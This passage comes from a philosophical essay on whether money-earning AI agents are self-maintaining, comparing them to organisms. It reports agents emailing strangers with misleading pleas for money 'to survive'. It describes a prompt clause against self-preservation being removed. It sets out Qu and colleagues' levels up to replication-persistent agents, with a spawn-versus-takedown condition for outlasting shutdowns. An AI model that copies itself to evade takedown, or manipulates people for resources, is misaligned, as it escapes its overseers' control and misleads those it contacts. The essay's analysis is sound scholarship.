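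In the most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents thought up fifteen businesses and ran them in the real world, and all fifteen lost money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which were current models at the end of November 2026, each started five businesses, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). After 77 hours, the businesses had made twelve sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742 in total.

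GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising, turned away paying customers because it interpreted the delivery rules very strictly, and lost an average of $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales but advertised heavily and lost $203 per business. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". That strategy works only when somebody else pays to run the agent. The losses leave out the cost of running the models, but an agent that paid for its own server would owe rent however little it did.

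In the simulation *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026), five language-model agents each managed twenty vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four of them earned less than a simple program that restocks by fixed rules. The models also ranked differently by return per dollar of inference than by return alone, so a more capable model may sell more and still be further from breaking even once compute is counted.

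Evidence also suggests that agents are getting better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, from start to finish. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best model had reached 16.1% by July. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs went from one agent-run machine to stores and cafes within a year, but this growth does not show that the stores cover the cost of the agents.

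Kiro, an AI agent that posts about making money online, makes a much larger claim, that an agent named Felix has shown $120,000 a month is possible. This claim is promotional and is much weaker evidence than the recorded trials. But those trials were small and mostly short, so they cannot rule out a profitable agent. Models are also improving quickly, so it makes sense to ask what an agent that did break even would have achieved.

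### Does earning count as upkeep?

An agent that pays for its model calls with its own earnings passes the contribution test. The parts that earn the money also meet C1, the first condition of the function test, because they help maintain the organization they belong to. These parts might include the wallet or a memory file listing which customers pay on time.

OpenLife passes only narrowly. Even if nobody had bought the book, sami would have received the same $15 allowance the next morning, so the sale gave it at most a few extra hours.

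The agents that Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs tested would not have counted as self-maintaining even if they had made a large profit, because their model calls would have continued until the experiment ended whether or not they sold anything. The trials measured whether agents can earn money, but not whether they can keep themselves running.

It seems better to count earning money as self-maintenance only when the agent's income itself pays for its running. A profitable agent can also help to keep itself going by giving its owner a reason to keep funding it, and Mossio and colleagues do allow loops that pass through other people, such as doctors. But householders also repair thermostats that work well and throw out those that don't, so if an owner's satisfaction completes the loop, thermostats maintain themselves too, as does every appliance worth repairing.

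### Paying and maintaining

C2 is harder to meet because it requires the agent's own organization to produce and maintain the part. An agent does produce some of its parts. It writes its memory files and can write new tools, and a program can create the cryptographic key for a wallet. But the agent spends its earnings mostly on a server and the use of a model, both of which other people made and maintain.

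The best argument that C2 still holds is that people often maintain things by paying others to do the work. A homeowner who hires a roofer is maintaining the house, even though the roofer does the repairs. If an agent pays for a server and technicians keep it running, the agent seems to be in the same position.

The trouble with the comparison is that the agent only rents the weights and chips it runs on. A model provider runs the same weights for thousands of customers. If one agent stops paying, it loses access, but the weights stay unchanged and the chips keep running for everyone else. So the fee buys the use of something that the provider would maintain anyway.

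The provider also decides when to replace a chip or retire an old model, and the agent can only choose among the services on offer. Any constraints that shape the upkeep belong to the provider's organization, not the agent's.

An agent that owned its server would have a better claim to being self-maintaining. One of sami's posts discusses a person who spent $48,000 on a machine with six graphics processors. If an agent bought that machine and hired a technician to maintain it, the machine would fall into disrepair without the agent's money, and the agent would decide what to fix and when. This meets C2 for the machine on a generous reading, but not on a stricter one, because the technician's skill guides the repair and the agent supplies only money and instructions. At the rate sami earned in its first 85 days, it would need about two hundred years to save $48,000.

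An agent that controls a machine may not maintain it. Bottleneck Labs gave the agent Saul full control of a Mac mini, but during the run the web browser used up all the memory and the computer froze for three hours. The company found no sign in Saul's records that the agent had noticed the problem. The operating system eventually restarted.

As for C3, an agent's parts do different jobs, but the parts it generates itself are mostly files, and the parts it needs to run come from elsewhere. An agent that rents its model and server therefore passes C1 but fails C2 for the things it rents. In the terms of Mossio and colleagues, the server is useful to the agent, as oxygen is to an animal, but has no function in it.

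### Food, shells and servers

Animals are considered self-maintaining even though they hunt or graze for food instead of making it. An agent that buys what it needs might seem to be doing the same thing in a different environment.

The answer depends on what the agent buys. Food is a flow, which the body uses up, while the enzymes and blood vessels that handle it are constraints, which the body makes for itself. An agent that bought only electricity would be in an animal's position. But each of its purchases combines a flow with the use of a constraint:

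| Purchase | What the agent's work uses up | What steers the work and outlasts it | Who keeps that in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Electricity | The weights and the chips that run them | The model provider |
| Server rental | Electricity | The server and its disk | The hosting company |
| Outside tools, such as paid web search | Electricity | The tool's software and data | The company that sells it |
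| Cryptocurrency payments | Electricity | The network's software and shared record of payments | The people who run the network's computers |

The weights fit Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint because they determine how a prompt turns into a reply and don't change while the model produces it. An agent that pays for a model call rents this constraint for a few seconds, along with the energy to use it, whereas an animal digests food with its own stomach.

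But animals also get some constraints from outside. A hermit crab lives in a shell that a snail made, and moves to a bigger one as it grows. Human cells need vitamin B12, which they cannot make and which their enzymes reuse without consuming. So getting a constraint from outside cannot by itself disqualify a system from being self-maintaining, or people would be disqualified too.

The closure test allows for this. A crab without its shell is in danger, but its enzymes, ribosomes and membranes still maintain one another. The same is true of a person short of B12, at least for a while. For an agent, the question is whether any parts that maintain one another remain after subtracting what it rents.

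An agent can sell something, use the money to pay for a model call, and use the call to produce something else to sell. This cycle fails the closure test for the same reason the water cycle does. The weights, the server and the payment network direct the money much as hills direct a river, and the cycle would continue even if the agent's fees did nothing to keep up the data centre, as long as other customers paid enough.

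Agents might one day make up a large share of a provider's customers, and their combined fees would then matter to its survival, because a provider without customers would close. But a fee still leads to a repaired server only through many steps, including the provider's payroll and a technician's visit. That link is too indirect to pass the closure test, as it was for the hunters and the cooks. An economy of agents, providers and technicians might count as self-maintaining in a looser sense, but the agent would then be one part of the self-maintaining system, as would the technician.

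The agent's store of files is a better candidate for closure. In OpenLife, one background process turns an agent's memories into a policy file about how to act. The policy influences what the agent does, and other processes record that in memory, so the memories and the policy help to produce each other. The agent also rewrites the file that describes who it is, which it reads every time it wakes. Masumori and colleagues call this a limited "self-reconstructive loop" and do not claim that it amounts to closure or autopoiesis.

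They are right to be cautious. Much of this rewriting is revision rather than repair, because a file on a disk doesn't wear out the way an enzyme does. If somebody deleted all of sami's files, the software could wake a new agent five minutes later that ran just as well, with different interests and no memory of the book. If the files maintain one another, they maintain sami's character, which is closer to the self-sustaining network of habits that Barandiaran and Almendros describe than to a body. Income would still be necessary to pay for the model calls that the rewriting takes, but paying the bill would keep the process running whatever the files contained.

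## Whether running out of money is like dying

An agent that cannot pay for its next model call stops working. OpenLife's designers treat an empty balance as the agent's death, and other agents have written to strangers asking for money to keep running. Whether the comparison holds depends on why death is bad for an organism. Philosophers in the organizational tradition say it is bad because an organism's parts do not last.

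### The same engine, standing still

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas considered the old comparison between an animal and an engine. Both take in fuel and give off waste. But fuel passes through an engine without becoming part of it, so an engine that runs out of fuel stops but remains the same engine. Food becomes part of the animal. Its body is the continuing result of its metabolism, so if the metabolism stops, there is soon no body left to restart.

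Many authors call this condition precariousness. The term is used mainly in the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that grew out of Maturana and Varela's work on autopoiesis and explains minds by how living things keep themselves going. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) call a process in a self-sustaining network precarious if it would stop or run down without the network's other processes. The process may also need things from outside the network, as a cell's chemistry needs sugar, but those things alone are never enough to keep it going.

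These accounts require precariousness because otherwise a system's activity would have nothing to accomplish. If a cell's enzymes lasted forever, the cell could stop making them and lose nothing, so it would be hard to say why making them was good for the cell. The requirement also helps exclude the two scripts that restart each other after a crash, since a script whose partner stops loses a safeguard but doesn't fall apart.

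Fragility alone doesn't give a system goals, since a sandcastle is fragile too. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that even a precarious, self-producing system needs adaptivity to have goals. An adaptive system can detect that it is drifting toward the limit of what it can survive and act to move away from it. Autopoiesis, or self-production, is all or nothing, so it can distinguish a living bacterium from a dead one but cannot explain why a living bacterium is worse off when sugar is scarce.

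Some agents have something like adaptivity. OpenLife's agents saved, waited and changed strategy as their budgets fell. An agent that checks its balance and spaces out its work responds to a limit before reaching it, much as Di Paolo requires, but that limit has a different origin from a bacterium's.

Not everyone accepts that the bacterium's limit matters to the bacterium. *Living systems*, which compares the enactive approach with Maturana's, raises the question of whether scientists should describe living things in terms of purpose when they don't describe the rest of nature that way. If Maturana was right that they should not, falling apart is no worse for a bacterium than stopping is for an agent, and the two differ only in mechanism.

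### A limit that someone wrote down

In 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier received an email from a program that introduced itself as an instance of Anthropic's Claude. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the email, in which the program wrote that somebody had given it a rented server, a metered model budget and a wallet holding $4.75, with 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. Nothing about the server or the model required a target of $10. The operator could have asked for $50 in a week, and the same program would have run on the same machine.

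But the fact that someone chose a rule does not settle whether running out of money is like dying. The mathematician John Conway, for example, chose the rules of his Game of Life, in which each square on a grid is on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on only if exactly three are. A pattern of five squares called a glider reappears every four steps, moved one square diagonally. When three of its squares are in a line, switching off the middle one leaves the grid empty two steps later.

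Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They argue that each type depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge and can therefore disintegrate without upkeep. The glider's grid and rules are hardwired, and its pattern emerges.

Conway chose the rules of the Game of Life, but none of them refers to gliders. A glider's end follows from what happens to single squares and from how the glider is put together, so its end is constitutive. A budget rule does refer to the agent, because it requires the software to stop the agent when its balance reaches zero. That end is stipulated, and whoever runs the software can change the rule to let the balance go negative, whereas no one can keep a starving bacterium alive by changing a rule.

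A prisoner's starvation also depends on a decision, however, because the jailer could provide food. Without food, the prisoner dies through a biological process that the jailer doesn't control. A person or company likewise decides whether an agent gets compute, and without compute the agent's process stops. But stopping leaves the agent's files and weights unchanged, whereas starvation destroys the prisoner's body.

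Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, argues that the limit on its agents is not arbitrary. In a statement posted as a screenshot by the journalist Smith (2026), Tang calls the platform's tokens "basically metabolism" and says that iLands did not invent their scarcity, because thinking uses electricity and compute. Thinking does use both, but an agent's balance is a poor measure of what they cost. Tang also says that the company pays much of that cost, so an agent can have a healthy balance while running at a loss to iLands. The company could also double every balance without using any more electricity.

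### Stopped, deleted and locked out

An empty balance can lead to several outcomes, and the theory treats them differently.

A stopped agent has lost only its activity. The provider still has the weights, the disk still holds the scaffold and memory files, and anyone with access can start the process again. While it is stopped, the agent contributes nothing to its own upkeep, so it fails the contribution test. But like Jonas's engine, it does not wear out from being stopped.

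Pauses are also routine for such agents. Between wakings, sami's main session was idle, although background processes such as memory maintenance kept running. Each new session began with only what the files supplied. Masumori and colleagues report that after the researchers lengthened the time between wakings, sami rewrote the file describing who it was around a message: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here." An empty balance lengthens the gap before the next session, and a top-up ends it.

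An agent may be gone for good if its files are deleted. Running out of money can cause this, because hosting companies commonly erase the disks of customers who stop paying. Without a backup, the agent's memories and its description of itself are lost, although the model's weights stay with the provider and can run another agent right away.

Something can be lost permanently without having been precarious. Burning the only copy of a diary destroys it for good, but until then the diary did not need anyone to keep writing in it to survive. If the individual is the network of habits that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, deleting an agent ends an individual, while pausing it does not. Even so, human habits weaken when people stop acting on them, whereas a policy file stays the same even if nobody reads it for a year.

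OpenLife comes closest to an exception. Its software continually reweights and prunes the agent's memories, which Masumori and colleagues compare to the way an organism maintains its structure. But the pruning runs on the same budget as everything else, so the agent stops forgetting when it stops running, whereas a body continues to decay after death ends its repair.

An agent that loses the only copy of its wallet key keeps all its other parts. Nobody can issue a replacement key, so the money stays forever in the payment network's shared record, where it can't be spent. Unlike a budget rule, this is a limit no operator can waive.

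On the organizational account, losing the key matters more than its size suggests, because the key controls payments without being used up and is one of the few parts an agent can make for itself. Losing it breaks the money loop at a point where the agent was arguably maintaining the loop. But the memory files don't decay without the key, and an owner can set up a new wallet in minutes. The agent is like an animal cut off from its feeding ground, except that it can wait indefinitely for a new source of money.

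Losing a key can do more harm if the key unlocks the agent's own encrypted files. The loss is then as permanent as deletion, because nobody can run the agent again even though its files are intact on the disk.

### Spores, embryos and tardigrades

Some living things can stop and restart, and while stopped they look like Jonas's machine at a standstill. If that ability meant a thing was never alive in the relevant sense, they would not count as alive either. Certain bacteria turn into spores when food runs out. Tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long, survive drought by pulling in their legs and losing nearly all their water, until instruments can detect no metabolism. They revive in water years later. Fertility clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, and babies have been born from embryos frozen for about thirty years.

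One reply is that dormancy is itself a form of self-maintenance, because the organism's own activity makes it possible. A bacterium builds the spore's tough coat and packs its DNA in protective proteins before it shuts down. Many tardigrades die if they dry out too quickly, because they need time to prepare.

That reply works for spores and tardigrades but not for human embryos, which do nothing to prepare for freezing. Technicians replace most of an embryo's water with protective chemicals, keep the tank cold, and thaw the embryo when someone wants to use it. The reply may also apply to some agents, since sami came to choose its own sleeping intervals and left a note for its next waking.

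The other reply, that dormant parts still decay, cannot by itself separate organisms from agents, because disks decay too, and often faster. Spores accumulate DNA damage, which they repair when they germinate, and dried tardigrades do not last forever. But at −196 °C ordinary chemistry almost stops, and a frozen embryo is damaged mainly by natural radiation, which acts very slowly. A hard disk left on a shelf will probably become unreadable long before the embryo is no longer viable.

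A better version of the reply compares what happens to each system in conditions where it can be active. A warm embryo has to keep its metabolism going or it dies within days. Nobody can keep one warm and idle, because the cold that halts its activity also halts its decay. The same goes for a tardigrade in water. An agent can sit idle on a running server, at room temperature, next to other running programs, and nothing happens to it. This fits Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, which concerns what happens to a process when the rest of the network is missing.

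Spores are the exception, since they can lie idle in warm, damp soil. The first reply still distinguishes them from agents, because the bacterium made the coat and the dry core that protect it. An agent did not make the disk that keeps its files safe, and its note to its next session would be just as durable if a person had written it.

It takes both replies to cover all three organisms, which should make a defender of precariousness a little uneasy. A harder case would be a bacterium that engineers had given enzymes that never wore out. It would be less precarious than its neighbours, so on a strict reading it would have less of a stake in its own activity, even though it swam toward sugar exactly as before. Some people will take that as a reason to doubt that precariousness gives organisms their goals. A defender can answer that the bacterium would still have to build new material to grow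 and renew its membrane, but this answer relies on the parts that the engineers did not change.

### Disks do fail

A defender can also argue that the agent's physical parts are precarious after all. Disks fail, chips burn out, and the files and weights would be gone within decades if nobody replaced the machines.

Large storage services renew an agent's files without the agent's help. They keep several copies of each file and automatically make a new one when a disk fails, and they do this for any file, including a stopped agent's. In OpenLife, people repaired failures and created accounts for the agents. When an animal's heart stops, the heart muscle starts to die within the hour, but an agent's disk ages at about the same rate after the agent stops.

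Weights can also lose their usefulness as the world changes, but an out-of-date map has not fallen apart.

A designer could build in decay, for instance by running agents on a computer where every file slowly loses characters, whoever owns it and whether or not any agent is running. An agent that kept rewriting its files to stay ahead of the damage would be acting much more like a cell. Like the glider, it would fall apart under rules that did not mention it. Its memory would be precarious, unlike sami's, but the designer would still have chosen the rate of damage, and the agent would still depend on weights and machines it did not maintain.

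### Agents that plead for their lives

Yun, an AI agent that emailed Futurism, had a token budget that "drains with every action" and had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside iLands. Tangermann writes that its profile picture looked like a preteen child. Jeff Sebo, who works on AI welfare at New York University, said in Koebler (2026), *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, that about forty such emails had arrived in a week, most asking for money in some way. Another agent wrote to the alignment researcher Cameron Berg, suggesting that whether a welfare researcher would pay an agent for honest work was an open question in Berg's own field.

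Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) accepts the need without question and describes the agents as "hustling to keep their own lights on". Koebler is more reserved and notes that the people who set up the agents could in theory make money from them.

According to Tang's statement, an agent with a zero balance enters "Deep Rest", a recoverable state. PawLogic's press release, *iLands launches* (2026), calls it dormancy and says that the agent keeps its history and assets. In September, 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in this state. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and use about 230 a day on average, so the starting balance lasts about two to six weeks. At Tang's rate of about 1,000 tokens to the dollar, Yun's $20 would have covered nearly three months of average use.

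Yun's email was therefore accurate about the budget but misleading about survival. Yun needed tokens to send another email, much as a car needs petrol to go another mile. If the money never came, Yun would stop, but its memories and belongings would remain in place. On the organizational account, a system needs something in the stronger sense when its organization falls apart without it. An email can't establish such a need, and a system can have one without reporting it, as a patient in a coma needs oxygen.

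What an agent says about staying alive can also change while its dependence on money stays the same. OpenClaw's standard instructions include a clause discouraging self-preservation, which Masumori and colleagues removed when they built OpenLife. Removing such a clause can change what an agent says, but not what it costs to run. An agent told that its balance was low could write the same plea whether or not that was true.

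Tang told Sebo that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emailed pleas, and that may well be right. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing by people who were short of money. A falling number and a platform that calls tokens metabolism are enough for a model to produce a convincing appeal without anyone at iLands asking for one.

The agents' conduct toward each other raises the same problem. According to PawLogic, a group called Sanctuary pooled tokens to rescue agents close to dormancy. Another agent spent most of its earnings studying architecture, earned almost nothing from it, and went dormant. One of its peers then spent tokens to light a virtual candle for it, and others did the same, although tokens are presumably also what would have woken it up.

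## Managing its own servers, and where the agent ends

An agent with plenty of money still stops if its server breaks down or the hosting company closes its account. It can pay for another server, but somebody has to notice the failure, rent the machine and get the agent running on it. Some developers want agents to do that work themselves. Such an agent would look after the files and processes that its activity depends on, which sounds more like what a cell does than paying a bill does.

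### Staying online

The simplest job is keeping one process running on one machine. Small supervising programs have done this for decades by checking whether a process still responds and restarting it if it doesn't. A language model can go further, for example by reading the error message and undoing the change that caused the crash.

Moving to another machine takes more steps, including checking that the new copy works. An agent that runs openly available weights has to move them too, while one that calls a commercial model can reach it from any machine. Running several copies at once requires coordination, since copies that share a memory file or a wallet can overwrite each other's notes or pay the same bill twice.

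Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels by how much of this work they can do:

- Level 1, tool-assisted. The agent depends on a human sponsor, as ordinary assistants do.
- Level 2, economically self-sustained. The agent controls its own money and breaks even, but it runs on one host or depends on one account. Shutting that down stops the agent, whatever its balance.
- Level 3, replication-persistent. The agent treats every machine as disposable. It can set up new instances, hand over its keys and memory, and carry on without human help.
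- Level 4, fully self-sovereign. The agent also changes its strategies, tools and code as conditions change, tests the changes, and reverses those that make things worse.

Real agents don't have to reach these levels in order. OpenLife's agents rewrite their own policies, and a background process builds some of the tools they lack, which resembles Level 4. But they depend on an allowance, which keeps them at Level 1.

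At Level 3, Qu and colleagues say, persistence becomes practical when new copies appear faster than anyone removes them:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which working copies come online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts, platforms or authorities shut them down. If each copy starts two others a month on average, and runs for a month on average before someone shuts it down, the number of copies tends to grow, but a lineage can still die out early by chance. In the simplest mathematical model, where copies start and stop independently, the chance that a lineage beginning with one copy dies out is λ_takedown/λ_spawn, or one half in this case. If it begins with ten copies, the chance is about one in a thousand. If takedowns outpace new copies, the lineage eventually dies out, however many copies it starts with.

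Real copies would not fail independently. If they all used the same provider's model, the provider could stop them all at once. The condition can also be met when every copy is short-lived, in which case only the lineage persists.

### What models can do so far

Models have become much better at the tasks involved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows success rates on the institute's simplified self-replication tests rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that success rates rose within a year from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, and from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

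These tests measure whether a model can copy itself when experimenters ask it to. They do not show that an agent could keep itself online for months. OpenLife's twelve weeks are better evidence on that, but people did much of the work. Researchers made repairs, and a seventh agent, kei, applied changes to code and settings under human supervision. When one of the six agents needed something that its software could not build, the software prompted a person to build it.

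### Who makes each part and who repairs it

The table lists the constraints that a Level 3 agent would depend on if it rented its servers and called a commercial model.

| Constraint | Who produces it | Who repairs or replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer | The model provider |
| Scaffold | Programmers, and the agent where it writes its own extensions | The agent, which copies it to each new host, and programmers, who fix its faults |
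| Memory files | The agent | The agent, which copies them to each new host |
| Keys | The agent, for its wallet; the services it uses, for the rest | The agent, which keeps copies; the services, which can reissue their own keys |
| Running process | The agent, using the host's operating system | Another of the agent's processes, which restarts it |
| Machine | Hardware manufacturers | The hosting company's technicians |
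| Power supply | Utilities and the builders of the data centre | Their engineers |
| Payment network | The programmers who wrote its software | The people who run its computers |
| Model provider | Its founders and investors | Its staff, with income from all its customers |

Electricity is a flow, but the wiring and power stations that deliver it are constraints. Unlike an ordinary assistant on someone's laptop, this agent maintains its own process, keys and memory, and helps maintain its scaffold.

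That improves its result on the function test. The wallet key meets C1 because it pays for the next host, and C2 because the agent created the key and carries it from machine to machine. Memory, keys and processes do different jobs, so the agent arguably meets C3 too. On a generous reading, then, the wallet key has the function of paying for hosts in much the same way that a heart has the function of pumping blood. The rented machine, the power supply and the weights still fail C2.

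The closure test is harder to apply. The process copies the key to a new host, and the key authorizes the payment that the host requires to run the process. The process and the key depend on each other without using each other up. If the agent runs open weights, they are also part of this loop, because they determine what the process does and the process copies them.

Copying a file may count as producing it. Biologists regard DNA as something a cell produces and maintains, even though the cell did not compose its sequence. The machinery that does the copying matters more. A cell copies its DNA with enzymes that it builds by reading that same DNA. An agent only gives the order to copy. Disks, network equipment and an operating system do the copying, and the agent's files do not help to make any of them.

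Montévil and Mossio allow a closed system to rely on outside constraints, so using somebody else's network does not disqualify the agent. But the agent depends little on its own loop. If it stopped copying itself, it would keep running until its host failed or shut it down, which might take years, whereas a cell that stopped making enzymes would soon die. An agent of this kind may therefore technically meet the definition for its files and processes, as the two scripts that restart each other may, but its files don't depend on the loop the way enzymes do.

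Frequent takedowns would make the loop more important, since an agent that lost a host every day would need to copy itself every day. The files still would not be precarious, because they would need copying only on account of the takedowns. Similarly, a rabbit population must breed quickly to survive where there are many foxes, but each rabbit has to keep its metabolism going even where there are none.

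### Tapeworms, gut bacteria and turkeys

Someone defending the agent could object that many living things would also do badly in a table like this one. Tapeworms have no gut and absorb food their host has digested. Many gut bacteria can grow only in the warm, oxygen-free conditions inside an animal's body. Breeders have made commercial turkeys so heavy that they can rarely mate, so farm workers inseminate them. All of them depend on others at least as much as a hermit crab depends on its borrowed shell, so if dependence disqualifies an agent, it seems to disqualify them too.

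Hintze (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, pointing out that no known organism builds itself from scratch. People need amino acids that their bodies cannot make, viruses use a host cell's entire machinery, and even a program that copies itself needs another program to run it.

But Hintze is defending language models against a different objection, that they don't meet a definition of life as a self-sustaining system capable of Darwinian evolution. Evolution requires offspring that vary and pass on their variations, so a model that copies its weights exactly can replicate but fails the definition because it cannot evolve. An agent's memory and scaffold could still vary from copy to copy, so a lineage of agents might evolve even with identical weights. Evolution is also different from self-maintenance, since a mule almost never has offspring but maintains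 itself as well as a horse does.

Defenders of the organizational account have several possible replies, but they can't argue that organisms take only materials from others and make all their own constraints, because hermit crabs use shells made by snails.

Defenders could also say that organisms control their dealings with whatever they depend on, but this standard gives the wrong result for the turkey. An agent that compares hosting companies and chooses one does more to arrange its own supplies than a turkey that eats what the farmer brings.

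López-Díaz and Gershenson offer a better reply, defining autonomy as "internal regeneration of constitutive constraints under material openness". On this definition, a system can take in anything from outside as long as it keeps remaking the constraints that make it what it is. A turkey rebuilds its own proteins and replaces its own cells, whatever the farmer does for it. Tapeworms and gut bacteria also make their own enzymes and membranes. Without the things that others make for it, the agent would be a set of files that nothing could run.

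The answer depends on which parts count as "constitutive". One could argue that only the memory files constitute an agent and that the weights are part of its surroundings, as the host's intestine is part of the tapeworm's. The agent would then regenerate everything that constitutes it. But the comparison fails when the outside part is missing. Biologists can keep some tapeworms alive in a dish of warm nutrients, where the worm's own chemistry continues without a host. An agent can switch from one model to another, but its memory files do nothing without a model.

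This reply does give a line that excludes the agent and includes the tapeworm, the gut bacteria and the turkey. It also excludes viruses, because a virus outside a cell does not rebuild itself. Hintze counts viruses as clearly alive, so anyone who agrees will think the line is in the wrong place, at least as a definition of life.

The line is also blurry. Mitochondria, which supply most of a human cell's energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They now make only thirteen of their proteins and get more than a thousand others from the cell. At some point they stopped being organisms and became parts of one, but nobody can say exactly when. The agent is not a borderline case, because it makes none of the machinery that does its work.

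Gut bacteria are another difficult case for Montévil and Mossio's rule that only the larger closed system counts. An animal and its gut bacteria do a great deal for each other, and if they formed a single closed system, the bacteria would be mere parts of it. They probably don't form one, because the bacteria depend on the animal much more than it depends on them. Mice raised in sterile laboratory cages with no gut bacteria still live and breed.

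### Which system would be the self?

So far, "the agent" has meant whatever pays the bills and moves between servers, but it is hard to say what that is. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that language model agents have trouble meeting even the basic conditions for being one thing. Those conditions are that an observer can tell an agent from its surroundings, follow it through a session, recognize it in a later session, and describe it without contradiction. But a language model stores nothing between calls, can answer the same prompt differently each time, and can run several agents at once. Adding a record of earlier exchanges helps, but then the agent's apparent persistence depends on who edits the record and how.

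Under the organizational account, we can instead find the agent's boundary by looking for the system that the activity maintains. There are at least four candidates.

#### The instance

An instance is easy to identify but is a poor candidate for a self-maintaining agent. If an instance copies its files to a new server just before the old server shuts down, the copying helps only the next instance, because the first ends with its host. Each of Sami's sessions likewise ended after leaving notes for its successor.

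#### The lineage

Reproductive organs pose the same problem for animals, since they help to maintain a different body from the one that makes them. The philosopher Craig Delancey concluded in 2006 that biologists need two definitions of function, one for parts that sustain an individual and another for parts that reproduce it.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, reply that one definition is enough. An embryo and the adult it becomes differ in shape and share almost no matter, but they are stages of one organization because each stage passes its organization to the next through an unbroken material connection. They argue that a parent and its offspring are related in the same way, so the two together form a self-maintaining organization that lasts longer than either. They describe the choice between looking at one animal and looking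 at two generations as a question of "zooming". Semen then has the function of fertilizing the egg under the same three conditions that give the heart its function.

This seems to support the case that agents can be self-maintaining, because Qu and colleagues also treat the lineage as what persists. If a parent instance and its copies form one organization, the code that sets up new hosts could have a function in that organization.

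An agent that copies itself to a new server does not meet the requirement of material connection, because the new server receives a pattern of signals and no part of the old server. Saborido and colleagues quote the philosopher of biology James Griesemer, who writes that reproduction is "no mere transmission or copying of form" but a flow of matter, in which parts of the parent become parts of the offspring. An egg cell, for example, comes with working enzymes, ribosomes and a membrane.

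A 2010 experiment suggests why the physical material makes a difference even when the pattern arrives intact. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium's entire genome from a sequence stored on a computer. The genome did nothing until they put it into a living cell of a related species, whose own machinery read it. A record of an organization becomes an organization only when something that already works takes it up. For an agent, the rented server corresponds to that living cell, and it is not a descendant of the agent's previous server.

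The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that some viruses do reproduce by copying form alone. Saborido and colleagues answer that this applies at most to molecules and simple clusters of them, not to a whole network of reactions that keeps itself going. On their view, a lineage of copied files would belong in the same group as the viruses.

Even without the material requirement, the lineage would need self-maintenance to pass on. Saborido and colleagues treat two generations as one self-maintaining organization because the offspring gets its self-maintenance from the parent. If each instance relies on people to produce its weights and machines, so does any series of instances.

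Hintze's experiments come closer to building offspring than copying files does. A coding agent wrote a 1,791-byte program, which Hintze calls a genome. Running the genome trains a small language model to reproduce the genome's own text. The model then writes out that text, which is run to train the next model. Hintze followed one line for three generations and drew twenty offspring from each model, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. All the others contained an error that stopped them from reproducing. The parent's output shapes how the child's weights are produced, but the surrounding software, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the code and draws the offspring, and it is the same for every generation.

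How an agent's copies hold their money also affects where one individual ends and another begins. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Each copy can have its own wallet, all the copies can share one, or each can keep its own and pay a share of its surplus to the developer. They expect the developer to have a stake in the early systems, since arrangements that pay the developer are the most attractive to build. If each copy has its own wallet, one can go broke while another thrives, so their interests can differ. If they share a wallet, a copy that keeps multiplying and never earns can bankrupt them all. Saborido and colleagues make a similar point about cancer. They argue that a theory that assigns a part a function simply because it reproduces itself might have to give tumours a function, whereas in their own theory a part's function depends on what it does for the whole. By that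 reasoning, a copy that multiplies without earning would be like a tumour in the group.

#### Every copy on the same weights

Two agents running on the same model may never interact, or may bid against each other for the same job, and the model's weights stay the same whichever agent wins. Limbs help keep the same body alive, so this is a reason not to treat the model as the individual and the agents as its limbs.

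The OpenLife agents give some idea of how separate such agents can be. Sami and another agent, uro, both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but sami mostly wrote essays while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Masumori and colleagues also measured how easily the six agents could be told apart by their output when nobody had messaged them. The score was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level. The score reflects topics and behaviour, which need not amount to stable personalities, and the agents remained hard to distinguish in group chat.

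Agents that share weights are therefore more like animals that share a gene. They do not form a system that maintains itself through their actions.

#### The agent with its provider, customers and staff

The last candidate is the whole chain of payments and repairs, from the agent's customers to the technicians who look after the servers. Hintze adds another link, since language models already write some of the code and training data that go into language models. This wider system produces far more of its own parts than any agent does.

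An ecosystem has no clear physical boundary, but its members depend on one another, and losing one can bring down the rest. Saborido and colleagues find the idea that an ecosystem maintains itself attractive, and think it fits ecosystems better than species. A similar case might be made for a network of agents and companies, although its links are indirect and the people in it would go on living if the agents disappeared.

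Even if the claim were right, the self would be the whole network, and the agent would be only a part of it, as a mitochondrion is part of a cell. What is good or bad for that self would depend on the network's survival, so replacing an expensive agent with a cheaper one might be good for it.

### Identity by signature

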